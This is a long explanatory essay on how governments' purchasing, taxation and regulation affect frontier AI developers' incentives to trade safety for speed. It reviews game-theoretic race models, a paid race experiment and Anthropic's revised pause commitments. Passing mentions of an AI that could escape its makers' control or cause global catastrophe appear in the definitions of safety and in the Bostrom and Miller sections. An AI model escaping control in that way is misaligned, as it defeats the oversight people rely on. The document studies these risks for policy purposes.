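# How governments, as buyers and regulators, shape AI developers' incentives in an arms race

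## The state as buyer, taxer and regulator of AI

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train the most capable general AI models of their time. These companies are called frontier developers. Governments buy AI systems from them for offices and armies. Governments also tax these companies, can own part of them, and decide which systems they may release and on what conditions. All of this affects what a company gains or loses by testing a model for another month instead of releasing it now.

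The extra month hurts frontier developers because they compete with each other. An AI race is a competition that rewards arriving first, so each developer or state gains by going faster than its rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that fear of being overtaken is enough to cause a race, even if there is no real rival. He gives the example of the Allies, who hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one.

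The prize is the part of the reward that goes only to the winner. When a newspaper breaks a story, it sells extra copies that day while its rivals sell their usual number, and those extra copies are the prize. People disagree about how much of the reward in AI goes only to the winner. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2019) took the extreme view, describing a "winner-takes-all prize" for whichever firm or government laboratory first builds an AI beyond human intelligence. The present market for AI models looks more like the newspaper market, with several developers selling similar products.

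An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A driver who speeds through a car park to find a space endangers pedestrians, but has no incentive to take that danger into account. In an AI race, the hazard externality is the risk that one developer's speed imposes on others, which the developer therefore leaves out of its decision. Bostrom argues that a project to build superintelligence imposes such a risk on everyone in the world, including people who never agreed to it.

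### Three powers over a developer

Procurement is buying by governments, together with the rules and contract terms that govern it. A school district buying lunches, for example, can set a salt limit that its caterer must meet, even though no law requires the caterer to cook that way for other customers. When governments buy AI, their money and their contract terms can affect developers differently. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), a research paper on the US government's slow uptake of AI, describes products that few private customers would order, such as software that checks compliance with export controls or scans financial markets for early signs of manipulation. Government money makes such products worth building, while the contract terms determine how well they must be tested first.

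A buyer's power to set terms depends on its size. A monopsony is a market with one buyer, or one buyer large enough to set the terms. Dairy farmers who can reach only one creamery, for example, must accept its price and standards or throw their milk away. Whether any government has this power over frontier AI developers depends on its share of their sales and on how many developers there are. Forethought expects frontier development to concentrate among fewer developers, which would leave the government with fewer suppliers to choose from and therefore less bargaining power.

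A developer that must give the government part of its profit, through a tax or an ownership stake, has less to gain from being first and may also invest less. In Emerj's interview summary *A Wealthier, Healthier Society through Increased Automation?*, James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College, considers lower business taxes one of the best ways to make AI arrive sooner. An ordinary profit tax takes the same share from careful and careless developers, so it can favour safety only indirectly, by making victory less valuable. An ownership stake can do more, because the shares may carry voting rights.

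A regulator changes what a developer may do and when, for example by requiring certain tests before any release. If the requirement is a common rule, a limit that binds every developer equally, then a developer that obeys it does not fall behind, because the rule slows all of them and leaves their order roughly unchanged. A requirement that binds only one developer gives its rivals a lead, so that developer has good reason to fight it.

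The same government can buy, tax and regulate AI, and using one of these powers can weaken another. Forethought warns that as agencies come to rely on AI, they may lose some of their ability to oversee the companies that supply it. An agency that cannot do its work without a supplier will hesitate to punish it.

### Two opposed claims

On one view, a government with a lot to spend on AI increases the reward for being first, which speeds up the race. Forethought lists this among the risks of its own recommendations. More use of AI by the US government would likely increase investment in AI development, which could leave society less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. Other countries might also see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own adoption.

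The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made a harsher version of the argument in 2025. It holds that talk of an arms race with China wins American AI firms support from their own government, and possibly from others. It says such talk also protects the firms from regulation, by making calls for accountability seem harmful to the national interest. AI Now counts direct investment, subsidies and export controls as part of this support, along with purchases.

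The mechanism is plausible, but neither text provides evidence of how large the effect is. Forethought's remark about investment is one line in a list of risks. AI Now describes how companies gain from the arms-race argument but does not show that it led any of them to train or release a model sooner.

The opposite view is that a government that buys, taxes and regulates can make safety a condition of success. The World Economic Forum article asked how to discourage the race, or at least reward competing teams for not cutting corners. Miles Brundage, commenting on Bostrom's book in the online reading-group post *Superintelligence 28*, suggested that if consumers reward ethical companies with their purchases, the better AI firms might invest a lot in safety out of self-interest. Brundage was writing about consumers in general, but a government is a consumer with an unusually large budget and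 the power to write its demands into a contract.

Forethought is also on this side. It mainly argues that the government should adopt AI early and steadily, because an agency with experienced staff can test systems independently, compare suppliers and supervise the companies it works with. An agency that waits until a crisis will buy in a rush, with less time for testing and security. The same paper therefore gives reasons both to fear government demand and to want more of it. It recommends judging each measure by its effects on adoption and security, rather than favoring speed or caution in general.

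Both claims can be true of the same purchase, because government money can draw more investment into the race while the terms attached to it force developers to test better. The outcome depends on whether a developer would rather meet the terms than lose the sale, and on whether the money goes to the first developer to deliver or to every developer that passes the tests. The claims conflict when a government pays for speed and is too dependent on the developer, or too worried about a rival state, to insist on anything else.

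### Early statements by Miller and Bostrom

Both arguments have roots in work published well before governments bought much advanced AI. Miller (2012), in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, considers a firm trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. He describes three possible outcomes: the firm fails and its investors lose money; it succeeds and they become rich; or the machine improves itself so fast that money loses all value, perhaps because nobody is left alive.

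Miller concludes that a self-interested small investor ignores the risk that a firm's research will destroy the value of money. He compares two research plans. One has a 50 percent chance of failure and a 50 percent chance of riches. The other has a 1 percent chance of each and a 98 percent chance of destroying the value of money. The investor could buy a government bond instead, but it would also be worthless after the catastrophe, so the investor considers only the cases in which money survives. In those cases, the firm beats the bond half the time under either plan, so the investor is equally willing to fund both. Miller compares such a catastrophe to pollution, a harm that no single investor has a reason to take into account.

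Competition makes this worse, which Miller explains with a story about conjurers who each choose how much power to give a genie. A genie with too little power is useless, one with too much kills everyone, and nobody knows how much is too much. A conjurer who learns that others are at work should reason that if the deadly threshold is low, somebody else will probably end the world anyway. The conjurer's own choice therefore matters only if the threshold is high, in which case it makes sense to use more power. Because every conjurer reasons this way, all the genies become more powerful.

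Miller's chapter discusses governments as regulators and military rivals, but not as customers for AI. He is pessimistic about regulation for three reasons. First, national rules would burden an advanced country's economy and military so heavily that most advanced countries would be wary of them. Second, no authority can impose its will on the whole world, and governments had already failed to agree on binding limits on greenhouse gases. Third, small groups of programmers could continue in secret. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller added that an investor who holds back changes almost nothing, since another company would go ahead, and that the technology's military value would eventually bring in nations anyway.

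The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply printed with the chapter, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely. Miller imagines one firm building the whole system in one go and remaking the world before anyone can react. Hanson told Muehlhauser that he would instead assume an industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product and each innovation adds a little. Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless to anyone who considers a sudden intelligence explosion unlikely enough. This is a large concession because the investor's indifference and the conjurers' reasoning both depend on a catastrophe that wipes out everything else. The comparison with pollution holds even without such a catastrophe, because a developer will give too little weight to harm that falls mostly on outsiders even when it is modest and builds up slowly.

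Bostrom expected governments to act more forcefully. He thought they would likely try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a rapid rise to superintelligence. They might also regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas, he thought, if political leaders took the danger seriously. But he doubted they would notice in time. He wrote that AI research, unlike brain emulation, needs only a personal computer, which makes it hard to monitor.

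Bostrom's and Miller's views on that point are now out of date. Bostrom argued that projects are easier to watch when they need a lot of physical capital, and frontier AI now needs an enormous amount. AI Now describes the European Commission's planned "gigafactories" for training large models, which would each hold 100,000 specialised chips. A government could hardly overlook such a building, though it may still misjudge what happens inside. Miller's other two reasons for doubting regulation, the disadvantage to the country that regulates and the lack of a world authority, do not depend on the size of the computers.

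Bostrom adds to the case for taxes and ownership by arguing that teams with a stake in each other's success will invest more in safety, because less depends on winning. He recommends that competitors invest in one another. He also proposes a "windfall clause", a promise that profits above some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, will go to all of humanity. The promise would be voluntary at first, and governments could later write its principle into law. Bostrom considers the clause nearly costless to adopt because almost no firm expects to reach the ceiling. But a firm that gives the ceiling no thought has no reason to slow down because of the clause, so weakening the race this way would probably require a share that starts at profits firms do expect.

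### Companies and states, models and uses

"The AI race" can mean a race between companies or between states, and Bostrom thinks some of the dangers differ. Rival states might attack each other's projects, the one behind out of desperation and the leader to prevent such an attack. Rival companies would probably do much less direct damage, but he thinks the overall result could be almost as bad, because most of the expected harm comes from competitors taking fewer precautions. In Miller's example of conjurers, a commercial competitor might take more risk or less if each success is worth less when others also succeed, as with gold. A military competitor that would suffer greatly from a rival's success, however, takes more risk.

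A government can set a common rule for the companies on its territory, but it has no such authority over another state. Miller told Emerj that if the United States chose not to develop faster chips, another country, such as China, would. Companies can use the same argument against rules at home. According to AI Now, industry invoked the race with China against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. The race between companies and the race between states do feed each other. Brundage wrote that arms races can come from market competition, state-driven research or combinations of both. Nvidia, the chip company, promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that each nation should be able to produce its own AI, and sells the chips that such a nation would need. Still, evidence that a rule would slow some American companies relative to others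 does not show how it would affect their position relative to China.

People also use "safety" for two separate things. One is the safety of the model, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend, how thoroughly they have tested it, and whether it could escape their control. The other is the safety of its permitted uses, meaning what a customer may do with a system that works. Neither guarantees the other, so a reliable model can still be used to run an oppressive surveillance programme.

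Several AI companies have changed which uses they permit. According to AI Now, OpenAI amended its policy in January 2024 to let militaries use its tools, Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security work that November, and Google dropped a long-standing restriction on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. People who object to AI weapons will see all three changes as a retreat, but the changes alone don't show whether the companies spent less time testing their next models.

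Forethought warns that automated military processes could escalate a conflict. A developer might refuse such a use because it does not trust its model to perform reliably there, so a limit on the customer can reflect a concern about the model. The developer could also refuse on moral grounds, even if it were confident that the system would work. Better testing might resolve the concern about reliability but not the moral objection.

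## How race models explain cuts in safety

Whether government money or rules would make a developer more careful depends on why it would cut safety. Economists study this with models that describe each developer only by what it can choose, what it gains by winning and what it loses in a disaster. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. For example, two shops may both open on Sundays because neither wants to close while the other is open, even though each would prefer a day off.

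Race models show the conditions under which developers would want to cut corners on safety, but they cannot prove that real developers do so. Governments influence some of these conditions, such as the size of the prize and the number of rivals.

### One choice between safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It was first a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a team that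 wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its "enmity". At 0, it does not care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1 both start with a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Because a win at this safety level avoids disaster about nine times in ten, the extra percentage point raises the team's chance of winning safely by about 0.9 points. The cut also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers that chance by 0.5 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and so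 does its rival. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal. Each team then has the same even chance of winning as at the start, but the risk of disaster has risen from 10 to 50 percent.

In general, when nobody knows any capabilities, the safety level is μ divided by the enmity times the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, in percent:

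| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

In this model, adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, and reducing enmity between them makes it safer. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because it makes the outcome depend more on skill and less on skimping on precautions. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and they rarely win against many competitors.

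Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it must cut safety until the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, because only then would the runner-up have to give up all precautions to catch up. A close race is therefore dangerous when all capabilities are known. But if enmity is low, as in the table's third row, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

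Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bostrom's advice that competitors invest in one another follows the same reasoning. But Armstrong's model leaves out a lot. Teams choose once, all the danger comes from the winner's AI, and time plays no part, so teams never have to decide whether to wait longer.

### Short races and long ones

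*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a theoretical model because data on the AI race are hard to get. In the model, teams must complete a number of development rounds. They share 4 units of income from intermediate products in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which is split if teams finish together. Safe work costs a team 1 unit a round, while unsafe work costs nothing and, in the main example, is one and a half times as fast. But an unsafe team may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned. It may also be found out in any round, in which case it earns no income for that round.

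Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which does not assume that teams calculate perfectly. In their model, 100 players compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some players always act safely, some never do, and others start safely and then repeat whatever their opponent did last. The researchers look at which of these strategies spreads.

In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 units a round to a safe team that wins it alone, which dwarfs the ordinary income. Suppose unsafe work carries a 60 percent chance of a setback. Leaving out the small sums:

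- Two safe teams split the prize and earn 50 a round each.
- Two unsafe teams finish sooner, which would bring them 75 a round each, but setbacks reduce this to 30 on average.
- An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize early, worth 150 a round, or 60 after setbacks. The safe team gets almost nothing.

Han and colleagues find that when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, both teams would be better off if both were safe, yet each earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does. Above 78 percent, unsafe work is so likely to ruin the team doing it that safe work spreads without any rule. Below 33 percent, the teams do better if everyone is unsafe. The lower threshold is 1 − 1/s and the upper is 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work, so a bigger speed advantage raises both. In the short race, teams that respond to unsafe work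 with unsafe work of their own do not change this outcome.

If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, so ordinary income determines which approach earns more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates the payoffs in a form that allows a worked example. If unsafe teams have a 20 percent chance of a setback and a 50 percent chance of being found out in each round, a team facing a safe rival earns 1 unit a round by working safely and 0.96 by working unsafely. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 1.8 safely and 1.2 unsafely. Working safely earns more in both cases, so it spreads. But two unsafe teams would earn 1.2 each, more than the 1 each that two safe teams earn, which is the reverse of the short-race dilemma.

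Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such a long race. That is hard to accept as advice to a government, because they define social welfare as the players' average payoff. They extend the model to setbacks that also hurt other participants, but the average still excludes harm to people who are not developing AI.

In the model, an unsafe team that is caught loses its income for the round but can still win the prize. In the short race, even a team that was certain to be caught would lose at most 2.4 units a round, compared with the 60 it can expect from the prize. An inspector who can only take away current sales would therefore barely affect a developer that believes the race is nearly over, so the penalty would have to threaten the prize.

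Cimpeanu and colleagues also model races in which not all players compete with one another. Arranging the players on a grid makes almost no difference. Unsafe work becomes much rarer in networks where a few players have very many connections, and a regulator might influence the whole population through those few. The original version probably fits frontier AI better, since nearly all of the few frontier developers compete directly.

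### The price of a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan measures time in months, which makes the model easier to compare with a real release decision.

Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and making models more capable. Its research share is the portion spent on making models more capable. Gan holds safety research at 5 percent of computing power. At a research share of 50 percent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

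The risk of a catastrophe that destroys every developer's business rises as models become more capable and improve faster, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Gan measures this risk as a hazard, a monthly rate that accumulates. At 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard after a year is 0.12, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

Delay lowers this total by giving developers more safety knowledge at each stage, but raises it by keeping dangerous systems in use for more months. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two thirds, so delay helps on balance. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and developers would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule. People who disagree about pausing AI may simply disagree about how much safety research reduces the hazard.

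A racing developer will delay another month only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least a certain amount, called the racing hurdle. Suppose three developers each have a business worth 1 if no catastrophe happens, and the prize for winning the race is worth 3. The prize is then half of the total value of 6. Each developer can expect 2, which is the value of its own business plus a one-third chance of the prize.

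Consider what one developer gains by arriving a month earlier:

1. It gets its money sooner. At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, this adds 0.25 percent to its expected value.
2. It has a better chance of the prize. How much better depends on contest sensitivity, which measures how strongly the chance of winning depends on arriving before rivals. Gan's value is 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start on two level rivals raises the chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. One month adds about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3, these are worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the developer's expected value of 2.

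The month is therefore worth 2.75 percent to the developer, which weighs this against the hazard. Each of the three developers contributes a third of the hazard, so one that waits alone removes only a third of what all three would remove by waiting together. Waiting also protects its rivals' businesses, but the developer does not count that benefit. It therefore waits only if a month's wait by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, which is 8.25 percent, or 8.3 rounded.

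For any number of developers N, monthly discount rate r, contest sensitivity κ and prize share π (the prize's part of total value), the hurdle is:

**Nr + κ(N−1)π**

With Gan's numbers, the racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.50 = 8.25% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5. If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, they all arrive together and none improves its chance of winning the prize. The rule also counts all of the hazard. The hurdle is then r alone, 0.25% a month, or about a thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

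| Baseline case | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete stop. Development still finishes in 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever developers do, a nearly 3,000-fold increase over that period. If developers bought fewer chips because they were doing less research, development under the common rule would take far longer. The rule is also best only for the developers as a group, since it leaves out benefits to customers and losses to anyone outside the industry.

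### How much weight Gan's numbers can bear

These inputs are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same group judged that a strict regime of outside safety assessments would lower the risk to about 40 percent, and Gan uses that figure as the risk with a 12-month pause at the start. The 40 percent figure determines how productive safety research is in the model, and therefore how much a month of delay lowers the risk.

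Gan assumes that developers race at a research share of 50 percent, then chooses the contest sensitivity that makes that share an equilibrium. At that share, a month of delay cuts cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of this, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The finding is therefore that if developers would race this hard at this level of danger, something like a large prize must be driving them.

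The share of the added risk attributed to the contest also depends on which of the two causes is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each developer first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every private gain from speed, including the chance of the prize, were three times as large. Correcting either cause would therefore slow the race a great deal.

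Gan repeats the exercise with a lower danger, a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, again choosing the contest sensitivity so that developers race at 50 percent. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier case. The contest accounts for 69 percent of this smaller gap if Gan removes it first, but 44 percent when averaged across both orders of removal, so on average the hazard externality now accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

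If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8 percent, no contest sensitivity produces a 50 percent race. Developers would go faster than that even without a prize, because a month of delay adds so little safety. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which is below this threshold. Those figures are not limited to a full-speed takeoff, so they should be somewhat lower than the number the model needs. Still, a reader who shares the typical researcher's view may find that the baseline assumes more risk than they do. The model also can't be fitted to a 50 percent race if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

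Gan states four limits of the model. Developers choose one research share and keep it, their safety effort is fixed, and customer revenue is left out. Computing power grows by itself, and the model does not track findings that reach foreign rivals. Safety research does not speed up as total computing power grows. The inputs are illustrative targets, not estimates of cause and effect. Gan derived the algebra and wrote the simulations with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and reports checking all the output.

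One result helps test this mechanism. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would consider the full risk its research added. Developers would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, which restores part of the head start, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

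### When rivals can see each other stop

Gan's developers each keep a fixed research share, so none can respond when a rival slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms respond, which makes restraint possible without any government. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so once both firms stop, they can keep earning safely from their existing technology.

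If the risk reaches a point where neither firm would want to continue even if its rival stood still, either firm can stop without fear of being overtaken. It can foresee that its rival will see it stop, decide that continuing alone is not worth the danger, and stop too. If such a point exists, the frontier does not move beyond it in any equilibrium. Competition can still push the frontier past the point where a monopolist would have stopped.

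This argument requires each firm to detect quickly when the other stops, and to think it sufficiently unlikely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Otherwise, the firms may race until disaster. Faster detection does not always help. At moderate levels of trust, it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which removes the equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

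In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research (work on making AI pursue intended goals), rises at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. In the simplest case of "pacing", two equally capable firms advance together along the threshold and face no risk of disaster.

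As a hypothetical example, suppose two evenly matched firms racing at full speed would each see profits grow by 10 percent a year, while safety advances at half that speed. Pacing would then lower their annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. If racing brings a constant hazard of 5 percent a year or more, they earn at least as much by pacing, but each may keep racing because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both possible, and the firms' expectations determine which occurs. High risk rules out perpetual racing. Faster safety progress and more patience about profits both favour pacing.

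In Gan's baseline, the race ends in catastrophe three times out of four. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model seem likely to abandon a race like that, though the two models are too different for numbers from one to apply to the other. The conflict fairly clearly arises because Gan assumes a fast race and has each developer set its research share once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and adjust as the race goes on.

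Real developers see each other's released products but not the models still inside the company. When Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a capability and revealing it, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where such lags could well be longer.

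In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's advice. But Armstrong's teams each make a single choice, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is doing while they can still respond. A government that publishes capability rankings might therefore make a race worse, while one that verifies whether a developer has paused might ease it.

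### Racing at a loss, and the number of firms

In some race models, developers don't slow down even though a catastrophe would harm them all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. The winner takes nearly everything and the follower can expect ruin, so firms prefer a slim chance of winning and surviving to waiting. The paper proposes making developers pay for unsafe deployment and sharing out the prize so that they gain less from being first.

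Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result and link it to the number of firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they shift resources from safety to speed, which makes the resulting AI more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

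Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. When there are few firms, UChicago Harris reports, they may put enough of the extra resources into safety to make the outcome less dangerous. The claim that government money makes the race more dangerous would therefore be most clearly right when there are many developers, and could be wrong when there are only a few.

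Gan also finds that competition raises the hurdle, from 5.0 percent a month with two developers to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. The research share rises from 11 percent to 50 and then to 95, the highest possible. For these figures, Gan assumes that a new developer does not add to the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If every developer adds its own hazard, each may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one to five developers.

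This agreement makes the case for fewer firms look stronger than it is. Polborn (2025), one of the three economists behind the resource model, had earlier found that the danger comes from having a second competitor, and that players beyond the second reduce recklessness. In that model, all players settle on the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. Going from three firms to two might then increase recklessness, and only a merger into one would remove the danger from competition.

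Competition can even make firms deploy too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy an AI whose safety is uncertain. An advantage for the first mover can cause a race to the bottom, especially when the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back so that it can learn from what happens when a rival deploys first. If every firm waits for another to go first, too few deploy, and a rule that delays release would make the problem worse.

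## Whether developers give up safety under competition

Race models make assumptions about how developers weigh speed against safety. Researchers can test these assumptions by having people play a race game for money, or by looking at what frontier developers have promised and done. Both kinds of evidence suggest that competition affects the choice between speed and safety, but in 2026 developers also stopped some of their work without waiting for competitors to do the same.

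### A race game with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a race model into an online game. They recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. Players competed in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

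Unsafe development also paid better. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

Only winners, including those who tied, risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. Their chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

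| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 units |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 units |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 units |

When the maximum risk was 90 percent, always choosing Unsafe was ruinous, yet players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason is the prize, which a player in a nine-round game could win outright with a single Unsafe choice if the rival always chose Safe. That choice carried a 10 percent risk of a setback but raised the player's expected earnings to about 99 units, from the 59 each player would expect if both always chose Safe.

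Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent, and that players' taste for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, whose players chose Unsafe more often. But 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe is no longer statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other.

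A rival's previous choice mattered more. In one of the main analyses, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is thin. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis ignores what players did in the first round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern: players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. That may be because players got ahead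 by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders included those most committed to it.

A game like this can show how people respond to a rival's moves, but it is weak evidence of how often a company would cut safety. The bonus was at most £5, and nobody had to answer to a board, a regulator or a court. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition contributed to Unsafe choices, especially as Unsafe paid more in every round. A player who expected to lose also had nothing to fear from a setback, whereas a developer in second place can still cause a disaster.

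A player's setback in the game also hurt nobody else, so the game left out the hazard externality. Players whose choices could harm strangers might have been more careful out of conscience, or less careful because someone else would bear the harm.

The copying matters for choosing between race models because the players behaved more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which respond to their rivals, than like Gan's developers, which cannot. If companies also respond to their rivals, one careless developer could make others careless, but visible restraint might also spread.

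### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the early versions named the safeguards each level of capability would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It dropped this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

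Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

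The later Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, ties delay to what rivals do:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
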